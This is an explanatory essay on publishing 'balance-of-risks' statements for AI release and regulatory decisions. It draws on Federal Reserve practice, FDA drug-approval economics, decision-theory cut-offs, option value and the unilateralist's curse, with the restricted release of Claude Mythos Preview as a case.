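# Balance-of-risks statements for AI release and policy decisions

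## What is a balance-of-risks statement?

A balance-of-risks statement is a regular public statement about two opposite errors that a decision-maker could make. In it, the decision-maker states which error it currently considers the greater danger, how much worse it considers one error than the other, or both. The term comes from central banking. The Federal Reserve (2000), the US central bank, adopted the phrase "balance of risks" for the announcement it issues after each meeting on interest rates. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that regulate them, could also make two opposite errors. They could err through excess caution, by withholding, delaying or restricting a system that would have done more good than harm, or through insufficient caution, by releasing or permitting a system that does more harm than good.

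### One release, two possible errors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to choose between these dangers in the spring of 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests, says that the new model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Defenders can use that skill to find and fix flaws, and attackers can use it to break in. Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, and limited them to cybersecurity work.

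If Anthropic was wrong to limit the model to a partner group, then a hospital or small software firm outside that group went without a tool that would have found the security holes in its systems, and some of those holes stayed open until an attacker found them by other means. If Anthropic had instead released the model to everyone, and that had been the mistake, criminals would have had the tool on the same day as the hospital, with more time and motive to use it.

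People disagreed at the time about which error was the real risk. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, noted that some observers doubted the model was so dangerous. But JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined the partner programme, and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called bank leaders to an urgent meeting. The restriction could not settle the disagreement, because nobody could see what a general release in April would have done.

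The two errors also harm different people. Harm from a bad release falls largely on third parties who never chose to use the model, such as the patients of a hospital that attackers shut down. Harm from a needless delay falls on would-be customers and the people they would have served. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes this second harm in an economic model. The model's regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, subject to a cap on the services that customers may lose and a deadline for every new capability. An AI company can find extra computing power for safety research by taking it from customers, who then get less service, or from its work on more capable models, which then arrive later. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent or from 25 to 14 percent,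 depending on the assumed risk at full speed. These figures follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the need to count what people lose through caution applies outside the model too.

The harm from withholding a good release is usually harder to see than the damage from a bad one. The standard example is drug regulation, and it comes mostly from critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* sets out the possible outcomes in a two-by-two table. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, and the error is corrected once they appear, but nobody knows who was harmed by the absence of a good drug, not even the victims, so the error never comes to light. The libertarian Cato Institute calls wrongful refusals "usually a media non-event". A scholarly paper, *Regulating Ambiguous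 Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015), argues that the FDA puts too much emphasis on the harm it causes by approving drugs, compared with the harm it causes by refusing them, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this bias worse. The paper cites the cancer drug Eloxatin, which the FDA approved in 2002, after at least 29 other countries.

The same article gives evidence that people harmed by delay can draw attention to harm that usually goes unseen. On 11 October 1988, AIDS activists staged a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. Its median review times fell by roughly half between 1993 and 2003. But AIDS patients knew they were ill and which drugs they were waiting for, whereas a small firm that a withheld AI model would have protected does not know that the decision to withhold it caused the firm harm.

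The FDA's bias may also carry over less to AI companies because the FDA earns nothing when a drug sells, whereas a developer loses revenue by delaying a release, and loses it sooner if a rival releases first. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) cites formal work on AI races in which teams have an incentive to skimp on safety to win. So fear of blame pushes a company towards too much caution, revenue pushes it towards too little, and an outsider cannot easily tell which is stronger. A bad release also cannot always be corrected as a bad drug might be. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it has published for anyone to copy.

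### Weighting, assessed balance and lean

A decision-maker could explain its position on the two errors by publishing any of three things, which people treat as the same in everyday talk about "being cautious".

| Term | What it reports | Example for an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | How bad the decision-maker holds one error to be relative to the other, apart from how likely each is | "We hold wrongly releasing this model to be five times as bad as wrongly withholding it." |
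| Assessed balance | Which error is the greater danger at present, a judgement that mixes likelihood with severity | "At present we see more danger in releasing this model too early than in holding it back too long." |
| Lean | The direction in which the decision-maker's next move is more likely to go | "Our next change is more likely to widen access to this model than to narrow it." |

The weighting is a value judgement. In an example from Viscusi and Zeckhauser, a life that a drug saves counts as 1 and a life that it takes counts as *w*. If a drug has a 15 percent chance of saving a patient whose *w* is 1.5, he would accept at most a 10 percent chance of it killing him, since 10 times 1.5 is 15. Clinical trials can estimate both probabilities but not *w*. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer a *w* of 1, which counts a death the same whatever its cause.

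Each of the three can change while the others stay the same. Suppose a developer uses the five-to-one weighting in the table and puts the chance that a general release would do more harm than good at 30 percent. Releasing then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, and withholding has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, so insufficient caution is the greater danger. If tests of a new misuse filter lower the estimate to 10 percent, the expected losses become 0.5 and 0.9, and the assessed balance shifts to excessive caution as the greater danger, even though the developer's values have not changed.

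Suppose the chance stays at 30 percent but a new chief executive raises the weighting from five to eight. The expected loss from releasing rises from 1.5 to 2.4, while the figure it is compared with stays at 0.7. The company is now considerably more averse to harm, but its published sentence about the assessed balance would not change. An outsider who had only that sentence would not learn of the company's greater aversion until later, when the filter arrived and the company was slower to release than its earlier conduct suggested.

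The lean can change on its own. Suppose engineers bring the filter forward from next year to next month. Today's model is as dangerous as before and the weighting is still five to one, but the company's next move is now much more likely to be a wider release. The Federal Reserve separated the lean from the risks in 2000, when it replaced its wording about the relative chances of a rate rise or a rate cut, known as its "tilt" or "bias", with wording about risks to its goals. Neither version included a weighting.

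### Who decides, and what

A central bank's main decision is where to set a short-term interest rate. When it raises the rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly, but firms also hire fewer people. A cut does the reverse. In its 2000 announcement, the Federal Reserve named its long-run goals as price stability and sustainable economic growth. The same move often serves both, as a cut does in a slump with falling inflation. The goals conflict when an event such as a jump in the price of oil raises prices and shrinks output together. A higher rate then reduces inflation but also employment, while a lower rate supports employment but adds to inflation. Changes in the rate also take many months to affect the economy, so the bank must act on a forecast, which can be wrong. It can therefore set the rate too high and put people out of work unnecessarily,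 or set it too low and let inflation take hold.

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, makes several decisions about each model over many months: whether to train it, whether to let staff use it, whether and to whom to release it, and whether to restrict it afterwards. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review, which it had never done before, and then opened an early version to its staff on 24 February. On 7 April, it announced that only partners would get access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions three limited forms of release: gradual release, access for approved users only, and access to a model that stays on the developer's computers. It also lists an unsolved problem: what criteria a developer should use to accept the sum of several risks when it can measure some of them much better than others.

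A developer can be cautious about releasing a model without being cautious about using it internally. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that releasing a powerful model to the public is much less risky than using it inside the company to build its successor, so a developer who dares not do the first should certainly not do the second. On that view, a company that withholds a model from customers but uses it to train the next one is cautious only about the smaller risk. Even if Patel's ranking of the risks is disputed, a developer describing "our caution" would have to say which decision it means. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now argue over whether to keep future models for internal use and even whether to train new ones, according to Axios reporting that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*.

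A regulator decides what developers must do and what they may not do. Under the drug model, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls approval regulation, the regulator requires tests before release, can veto the release based on the results, and can later order new warnings or take the product off the market. Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of this model would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define and nobody has reliable probabilities for the harms. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) proposes a gentler approach, in which the regulator chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, and uses the trial's results to decide on public release or withdrawal. More intrusive tools include outside evaluators with the access of an employee and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Both are among the principles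 for legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which are discussed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Regulators can make both errors too. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes their dilemma: premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, while slow ones could mean living with high risk. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.)

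### Would publishing any of this help?

Outsiders can use such a statement to predict what a developer or regulator will do and to judge what it has done. The Mythos decision shows how little information they have for this. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low, and it said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published framework that ties its safeguards to its models' capabilities, did not require the restriction. Even someone who knew that policy well would have found no reason in it to expect the restriction.

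The company later explained its decision by pointing out that the model's hacking skills can be used for both attack and defence, but two companies with different views could give that explanation. One thinks a serious wave of attacks is unlikely but would be far worse than leaving flaws unrepaired. The other thinks the attacks are likely but no worse than the unrepaired flaws. Both would restrict the model in April. Once better safeguards made attacks rare, the second would release it, while the first might still hold back. A published weighting would let readers know in advance which view the company held.

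Such a statement might also be worth very little. A company could announce that it gives heavy weight to the harm from a wrong release, be praised for prudence, and then lower its estimates of the probability of harm whenever it wanted to release a model. Kaivanto raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can put honest figures on the costs of wrongly stopping a model and wrongly allowing it. A general-purpose model has such open-ended uses that nobody can list those costs, and interest groups would fight over whatever figures a regulator chose. The question is whether publishing a weighting, an assessed balance or a lean would make decisions about AI easier to predict and judge, or would mainly give developers, lobbies and governments something new to manipulate.

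Hardly anyone has put the question in this form. The nearest proposal is one item in a survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The survey defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether such companies should publicly state their views on the risks and benefits of AGI, "including the level of risk they are willing to take". 86.3 percent agreed and one person disagreed. This support is weaker than it looks, because average agreement across all 50 items was 85.2 percent. Stating a tolerable level of risk also limits only one kind of error, and leaves open how much benefit a company would give up to stay below that level.

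Some informal writing comes close to a balance-of-risks statement. The post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* asks companies to explain why they are going ahead despite the dangers they acknowledge. In a discussion of *Principles for the AGI Race*, one participant considers requiring benefits to exceed costs tenfold, then settles on requiring something like a 95 percent chance that going ahead does net good, after adjusting for the company's bias in its own favour. This is a cautious decision rule, but nobody in that discussion suggests that companies regularly publish such a figure and revise it in public.

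The proposal is thus an analogy with little literature of its own. Drug approval provides no statement to copy, though it may look like a closer precedent than interest rates. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that outsiders cannot readily observe how the FDA balances safety against benefit, and that a 2012 law ordered the agency to adopt a structured framework for doing so but did not specify how to weigh the two. Central banks have published their assessments of the balance of risks for more than two decades, long enough for economists to compare the wording with the decisions that followed.

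## How does a weighting of the two errors lead to a decision?

To reach a decision, the decision-maker has to combine the weighting with a probability. Suppose a developer has finished a model and puts the probability that it is dangerous at *p*. A model is dangerous here if releasing it would do more harm than good, and safe otherwise. Let *H* be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the loss from withholding a safe one, with no loss from either correct decision. The losses can be measured in any unit, such as lives, dollars or years of healthy life, as long as both use the same one.

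Releasing the model has an expected loss of *pH*, because the loss arises only if the model is dangerous. Withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is therefore the better choice when

*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*.

Adding *pD* to both sides and dividing by *D* + *H* gives

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*).

The fraction on the right is the cut-off, the highest probability of danger at which the developer should still release. It depends only on the ratio of *H* to *D*, which is the weighting. If a wrong release is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the cut-off is 1/100, or 1 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10 percent, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 percent. The developer in the earlier example, which weighted the errors five to one, had a cut-off of one in six, or about 17 percent, so it withheld the model at a 30 percent probability of danger and would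 have released it at 10 percent.

Dangerous models can do very different amounts of damage, so *H* has to be an average over all of them. If 99 out of 100 dangerous models did damage of 1 and the other one did damage of 10,000, *H* would be about 101, and nearly all of it would come from that one model. Two people who agree about ordinary misuse can still estimate *H* very differently if they disagree about a rare catastrophe.

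### Why a release does not reveal the weighting

A company's conduct is not a reliable guide to its values, and a company that withholds its model is not necessarily the cautious one. An example with two imaginary labs shows why.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting (*H*/*D*) | 99 | 9 |
| Cut-off | 1% | 10% |
| Estimated probability that its model is dangerous | 0.5% | 20% |
| Decision | Release | Withhold |

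Relative to a wrong refusal, lab A gives a wrong release eleven times as much weight as lab B does, yet lab A releases and lab B does not. The labs may have built different models, or they may have interpreted the same test results differently. An outsider who sees only the decisions cannot tell which explanation is correct.

Even an outsider who knows *p* learns only an upper or lower limit on *H*/*D* from each decision. If a lab releases, its *H*/*D* is below (1 − *p*)/*p*, and if it refuses, its *H*/*D* is above that figure. Lab A's weighting is therefore below 199, and lab B's is above 4. These ranges overlap so much that the outsider still could not say which lab minds harm more. Many decisions at different probabilities would narrow the ranges if the weighting stayed the same, which is why economists who estimate a central bank's weighting (they call it lambda) rely on a long run of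 interest-rate decisions. A frontier developer, however, makes only a few major releases a year.

### The value of waiting

The developer often has a third option, which is to wait and run more tests. Suppose that waiting causes a loss of *d* but reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then make the right choice, so its total loss would be *d*. Waiting is therefore best when *d* is smaller than both *pH* and (1 − *p*)*D*.

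With *D* set at 1, lab A's *H* is 99. Releasing now has an expected loss of 0.005 × 99, or 0.495, and withholding for good has an expected loss of 0.995. Lab A should therefore release today if that is its only chance, but if it can wait, it should do so when the loss from the delay is less than 0.495. That is almost half the loss from never releasing a safe model.

Real tests are less informative. If the test caught only half of all dangerous models and never flagged a safe one, lab A should wait only if the delay would cause a loss of less than about 0.25. A delay that taught it nothing would only add to its loss. Information is worth most to a developer whose *p* is close to its cut-off. With the same weighting and a *p* of exactly 1 percent, releasing and withholding both have an expected loss of 0.99, and lab A should accept a loss of almost that much to learn whether the model is dangerous.

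This calculation assumes that the developer can still release the model after waiting but cannot undo a release. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out the general principle in 1974. Someone who takes an irreversible step gives up the chance to act on what they learn later. Economists call the value of that chance "option value", and it counts against the irreversible step even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

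The principle favours delay only to the extent that the release is irreversible. A developer that can switch a model off as soon as problems appear might do better to release it and monitor it. On regulation, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that instruments that apply after harm occurs, especially liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. Waiting can also remove options. *Radical Optionality*, which urges governments to build the capacity to regulate AI now, warns that if they act too late, they may no longer be able to govern it meaningfully.

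*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies option value to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Nobody knows whether or when a disaster will happen, and if one does, some of the sectors that have switched by then will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability. A risk-neutral planner decides when each sector should switch.

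The planner's rule is a version of the cut-off. A sector should switch once its extra output exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster in the near future, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the damage from being stuck. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the expected loss falls and more sectors should switch, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up only when the planner is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

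In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have switched would then be stuck with the new technology, with damages of one to five times their output. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. By then, the probability of a disaster has fallen to about 3 percent under their formula for learning. If growth rises to 3.8 percent, the best plan takes almost 60 years.

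When the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. This seems odd, but there are two reasons for it. The damage grows as fast as the capability does, and faster growth puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of that value. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it faster.

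Acemoglu and Lensman say their inputs are hugely uncertain, so the 40 years shouldn't be taken as advice. Even more important for AI releases, their model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people find out what a system does mainly by using it, delaying its release also delays the evidence, which makes a limited early release more attractive. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that case to future work, and add that faster adoption can be optimal if regulation can prevent misuse.

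### The rule applied to drug trials

Nobody has measured *H* and *D* for an AI model, but researchers have done so for medicines. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) look for the error rate in drug trials that would cause the least expected harm. In a typical trial, half the patients get the new drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment, and the drug passes if the first group does better by a large enough margin. By convention, that margin lets a useless drug pass 2.5 percent of the time, whether the disease is mild or fatal.

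An earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the method in full. It scores harm per patient on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Approving a useless drug with side effects scores 0.07, based on US data on harm from medical treatment. Refusing an effective drug scores the same as the disease itself, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The calculation starts from even odds that the drug works. It also counts the harm to trial patients who take a useless drug and to everyone who waits longer because the trial is bigger. A computer can then find the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

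For pancreatic cancer, the best false-approval rate is 27.9 percent in the working paper and 23.9 to 27.8 percent in the published version, roughly ten times the conventional 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, it is 1.2 to 1.5 percent, which is below the convention. By this measure, the FDA is too cautious about pancreatic cancer and too lenient about prostate cancer, because it applies a single standard to diseases with very different weightings of the two errors.

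The cut-off formula gives the same result. With *D* at 0.71 and *H* at 0.07, the regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug unless the probability that it is useless exceeds 91 percent. A drug that only just reaches Montazerhodjat and Lo's pass mark has almost exactly that probability of being useless. Most drugs that pass would do so by more, and about 22 percent of all approved drugs would be useless. The cut-off is so high because a dying patient loses far more by missing a good drug than by taking a useless one.

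Montazerhodjat and Lo also start from the 2.5 percent convention and work out the disease for which it would be right. That disease would be rare, with 15,000 to 25,000 patients, and have a severity of 0.02 to 0.04, at or below the mildest of the 25 leading causes of death they examine. At that severity, a wrong approval is roughly two to four times as bad as a wrong refusal. So readers can infer a weighting from a fixed rule, but not from a single decision, because the rule specifies what the regulator would do with any result.

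The figure of 27.9 percent is probably too high. The calculation counts the entire burden of the disease as the harm of a wrong refusal, as though an effective drug would cure it, but the trials it models test for a fairly small improvement. If the drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the two errors would be about equally bad and the cut-off would fall from 91 to about 50 percent. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Readers can make this correction only because Montazerhodjat and Lo published their *H* and *D*.

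### Whose harm, and whose benefit?

A pancreatic cancer patient and the shareholders of a drug company would choose different values of *H* and *D*, as would an AI developer and the public. A developer bears only part of the harm its model does to strangers, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. It also receives only part of the benefit, since many users would gain more from the model than they pay for it.

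Suppose society's weighting is 99 to 1, with a cut-off of 1 percent, and the company bears a tenth of the harm and earns half of the benefit. The company's *H* is then 9.9 and its *D* is 0.5, so its weighting is about 20 to 1 and its cut-off is 4.8 percent. It would release a model with a 3 percent chance of being dangerous, although society would want the model withheld. Competition can widen the gap. If a rival is about to sell a nearly identical model, society loses little when the company withholds its own, but the company loses customers.

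In the model by Acemoglu and Lensman, firms adopt the new technology too early, or at best on time, because they keep all of its output and bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so they might adopt the technology first when they should be among the last. A tax on each firm equal to the expected damage it does not bear would correct both problems, but the government would have to know the damage in each sector. A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot change its order. A cruder alternative is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

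A regulator has private losses too, but they push it toward too much caution. Viscusi and Zeckhauser find that fear of blame makes the FDA more cautious than patients' interests justify. Anyone who publishes a weighting would therefore have to say whose losses it covers. The company in the example could honestly announce a ratio of 20 to 1, and readers might think that strict, although society would want a ratio five times as high.

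### When several developers decide separately

Even developers with no selfish motives would release too much if each decided alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the step is taken if even one member goes ahead, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

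If releasing a certain kind of model has a true value of −1 and developers' estimates of that value have a standard deviation of 1, a single developer would release the model by mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so rises to about 50 percent with four developers and above 80 percent with ten, even though each developer is as careful as before.

Each developer can compensate by requiring a higher estimated value before it acts. When its estimate is favourable, it can ask what the model is probably worth given that everyone else who could have released one has held back. In a worked example by Bostrom and colleagues, the best policy for a group of four is to act only if the estimated value is at least one standard deviation above zero. The group could also take a majority vote, leave the decision to an existing institution or pool its information.

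Publishing their assessments of the balance of risks would let developers pool information. If a developer saw little danger in a release, but read that four competitors with similar models saw a lot, it would have reason to doubt its own estimate. The competitors' assessments would be useful even without a full explanation, which they might have to withhold because the details that would settle the disagreement could also help an attacker.

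AI developers probably suffer less from this bias than the simple model implies. They run many of the same tests and read the same research, so their errors are partly shared, and when all the estimates are wrong in the same way, the most optimistic one is not much worse than the rest. The bias reverses when any single party can block a step, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If releasing an AI model required the consent of several regulators, the most pessimistic of them would decide, resulting in excess caution.

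Bostrom and colleagues use history to question their own advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Many advances also came from people who defied the opinion of their time. They answer that people may remember the successes and forget the failures, and that other pressures may once have held individuals back too much. Neither reply shows which error is the greater risk for AI, where commercial pressure already favours release.

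### What if nobody knows the probability?

All of these calculations need values for *p* and *H*, and for frontier AI there may be none worth using. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem with drug safety. A regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver knows what liver damage looks like and roughly how harmful it is, and needs only to find out how often it happens. With frontier AI, nobody can even list the things that might go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues ask how anyone using Acemoglu and Lensman's model would estimate the damages before they occur.

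Their own answer is adapted from insurance. One team would write detailed accounts of possible disasters, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability of each and the loss it would cause, in repeated rounds. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government questionnaire describes a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the wind speed, and insurers must estimate their losses from it. The method would produce figures for AI, though it could take a long time to find out whether they were accurate.

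The rule can also work with rough figures, because the developer needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1 percent, an estimate of "between 5 and 40 percent" is precise enough to justify withholding the model. Rough figures are not enough when the range includes the cut-off, as "between 0.1 and 5 percent" does, or when *H* is so uncertain that the cut-off could be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. More testing may help, but if it does not, the developer needs another way to choose.

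In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of proof should not stop people from guarding against serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that his defence relies on maximin, a rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad and ignores probabilities. As a general rule, maximin is absurd. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, even if the 15 is 99 percent certain. For AI, it would mean withholding every model for which *H* exceeds *D*, however small the chance of harm.

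Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance, and he thinks climate change may qualify too. Some AI releases might meet all four conditions, such as a model that could plausibly help someone start a pandemic and whose main commercial use is writing slightly better marketing copy. Claude Mythos Preview doesn't fit the conditions well. A hospital that would have used it to find its own security holes would care a lot about not having it, and an attack through one of those holes could also be unacceptable.

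Rules that don't use probabilities can also disagree with one another. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what happened and the best that could have happened. The encyclopedia gives the example of a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, maximin favors doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 instead of −17. Minimax regret favors adding the chemical. The largest possible regret from adding it is 5, for the harm to the animals, while doing nothing leads to a regret of 7 if the chemical would have saved the lake. Supporters of minimax regret like it because it counts benefits that the decision-maker gave up, and so takes both errors into account.

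In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes strong precaution for ignoring one of the errors. He takes the strong version to require regulation of anything that might endanger people or nature, however weak the evidence and however high the cost. A country that gives up nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. If every possible risk calls for a ban, the principle forbids both using nuclear power and giving it up. Sunstein concludes that strong precaution gives no guidance, and only seems to because people look at one risk and overlook the others. He does not object to weaker versions, including the European Commission's official account, which calls for examining the costs of both acting and not acting.

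Defenders reply that he criticizes a version of the principle that is easy to refute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. That is a fair answer to the charge of paralysis. But a defender who says that one danger is greater than the other is comparing *H* with *D*, and no longer relying on precaution alone.

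The two sides have since moved closer together. In his book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein accepts maximin for extremely bad outcomes when science cannot supply probabilities. In *Maximin* (2020), he still calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but attractive under four conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a middle course that gives the worst case extra, but not exclusive, attention. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a particular danger meets the conditions, and a developer that invoked precaution could be asked to show that its model meets them. Sunstein does not consider the problem solved. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he describes his closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision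 theorists.

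## What do central banks say about their balance of risks?

The US Federal Reserve indicated which way it might next move interest rates long before it made statements about the balance of risks. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, sends instructions after each meeting to the trading desk in New York that carries out its decisions. From 1983 to 1999, those instructions also indicated the likely direction of the Committee's next move, if it made one. Thornton and Wheelock, in *A History of the Asymmetric Policy Directive*, trace this practice to a disagreement in February 1983. A few members wanted to cut rates at once to help the economy, while others feared that fast growth in the money supply would push up inflation. The chairman, Paul Volcker, proposed a compromise that both sides could accept, which was to leave policy unchanged but add that "lesser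 restraint would be acceptable" if money growth slowed appreciably.

The Committee's wording became a code in which "somewhat" was stronger than "slightly" and "would" was stronger than "might". In July 1997, the Committee wrote that "somewhat greater" restraint "would" be acceptable and that "slightly lesser" restraint "might" be, so anyone who knew the code could tell that it leaned towards higher rates. Between February 1983 and November 1999, the instructions leaned towards either higher or lower rates on 58 percent of business days.

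Even informed readers disagreed about what a lean meant. Thornton and Wheelock list three interpretations: it gave the chairman more freedom to change rates between meetings, it predicted the next move, or it was a concession that persuaded unhappy members to vote with the majority. The Fed never gave an official interpretation. Vague wording helped members agree but made it harder for others to know what they had agreed to. At the 1983 meeting, Governor Lyle Gramley wanted the instructions to include the figures that would trigger a cut, but the Committee left them out because the outlook was too uncertain.

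### The three-option sentence

For most of this period, outsiders learned of the lean only weeks later, from the minutes. In December 1998, the Committee decided to announce major shifts in its view immediately, and it first did so in May 1999. The Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the FOMC's Disclosure Procedures* (2000) describes how people then did not know how to interpret the language, what period it covered, or whether a change in wording amounted to a major shift. After the Committee announced a lean towards higher rates, financial markets seemed to overreact to later economic news.

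A working group spent the autumn on the problem. The Committee adopted a new procedure in December 1999 and announced it the following month. It would issue a statement after every meeting, even if nothing had changed, and each statement would contain a fixed sentence about the risks to its two long-run goals. The Committee would choose one of three endings, and describe the risks in the foreseeable future as:

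- "balanced" for both goals
- "weighted mainly toward" a build-up of inflation
- "weighted mainly toward" a weak economy.

This sentence gives an assessed balance, not a weighting, even though it uses the word "weighted". The Committee chose "mainly" to allow for times when it might see both dangers but consider one larger.

The Fed wanted people to stop treating its words as a forecast of its next move. It warned that an unbalanced judgement "would not necessarily trigger either a current or a subsequent policy move", and new information could still change the decision. The Fed also removed the sentence about the future from its instructions to the trading desk, so the sentence appeared only in the public statement and the minutes.

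The fixed menu solved part of the 1999 problem, since readers no longer had to guess whether a small change in wording mattered. But the Committee would use the same words whether it thought inflation was slightly or much more dangerous than economic weakness.

### Two goals, two judgements

The menu also had no option for inflation that was too low. That became a problem in 2003, when US inflation was already low and officials worried that it might fall further. In March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the Committee declined to choose any of the three endings because the uncertainty was too great. In May, it judged growth and inflation separately. It thought growth was about as likely to turn out too strong as too weak, and that an unwelcome fall in inflation, though unlikely, was more likely than a rise. Overall, it considered the risks weighted towards weakness.

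Readers could now see which goal was causing the concern, but not how bad the Committee thought missing that goal would be. The Committee had described the chance of a substantial fall in inflation as minor, so readers who wondered why it got so much attention had to infer that the Committee thought falling prices would be unusually harmful.

In later years, the Committee varied its wording more freely. In September 2024, it judged the risks to its employment and inflation goals to be "roughly in balance", and on the same day it cut its target rate by half a percentage point, twice its usual step. The judgment and the cut were consistent because the Committee had kept the rate high to fight inflation, and a rate that high was harder to justify once inflation was no longer the greater danger. "In balance" therefore did not mean that the rate would stay the same.

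The statements in 2025 tracked a shift in the other direction. In June, the Federal Reserve said only that the Committee was attentive to risks on both sides of its mandate. In September, it added that "downside risks to employment have risen" and gave the shift in the balance of risks as a reason for cutting rates by a quarter of a point. It was still pointing to those risks in December. The September statement is about as close as the Committee has come to explaining a decision by its assessed balance. But the Committee did not say whether the risks to employment now outweighed the risks from inflation, which was above target and had moved up.

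### A shorter statement in 2026

By April 2026, the Federal Reserve no longer gave its judgement of the balance of risks. It again described the Committee as attentive to the risks on both sides, and promised to assess "the balance of risks" before changing rates again. However, the Committee also wrote that it would consider the extent and timing of "additional" adjustments to its target rate. The word "additional" still suggested a lean towards cuts, because the latest adjustments had all been cuts.

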